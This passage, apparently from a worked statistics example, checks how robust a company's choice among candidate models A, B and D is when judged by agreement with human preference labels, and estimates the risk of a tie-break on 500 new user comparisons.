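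Applying the same rule to half the table at a time confirms that the choice is fragile. The rule selects A from the panel's labels alone or from everyday prompts alone, B from ordinary users' labels alone or from specialist prompts alone, and D from none of these halves.

The tie-break therefore decides between B and D. The company collects 500 new comparisons from ordinary users, half on everyday prompts and half on specialist ones. If the figures in the table are accurate, B agrees with these users 73% of the time and D 71%. B would then score higher in about five out of six samples of this size. If D scored higher by chance, the company would choose D and lose only 2 percentage points of agreement with its users.
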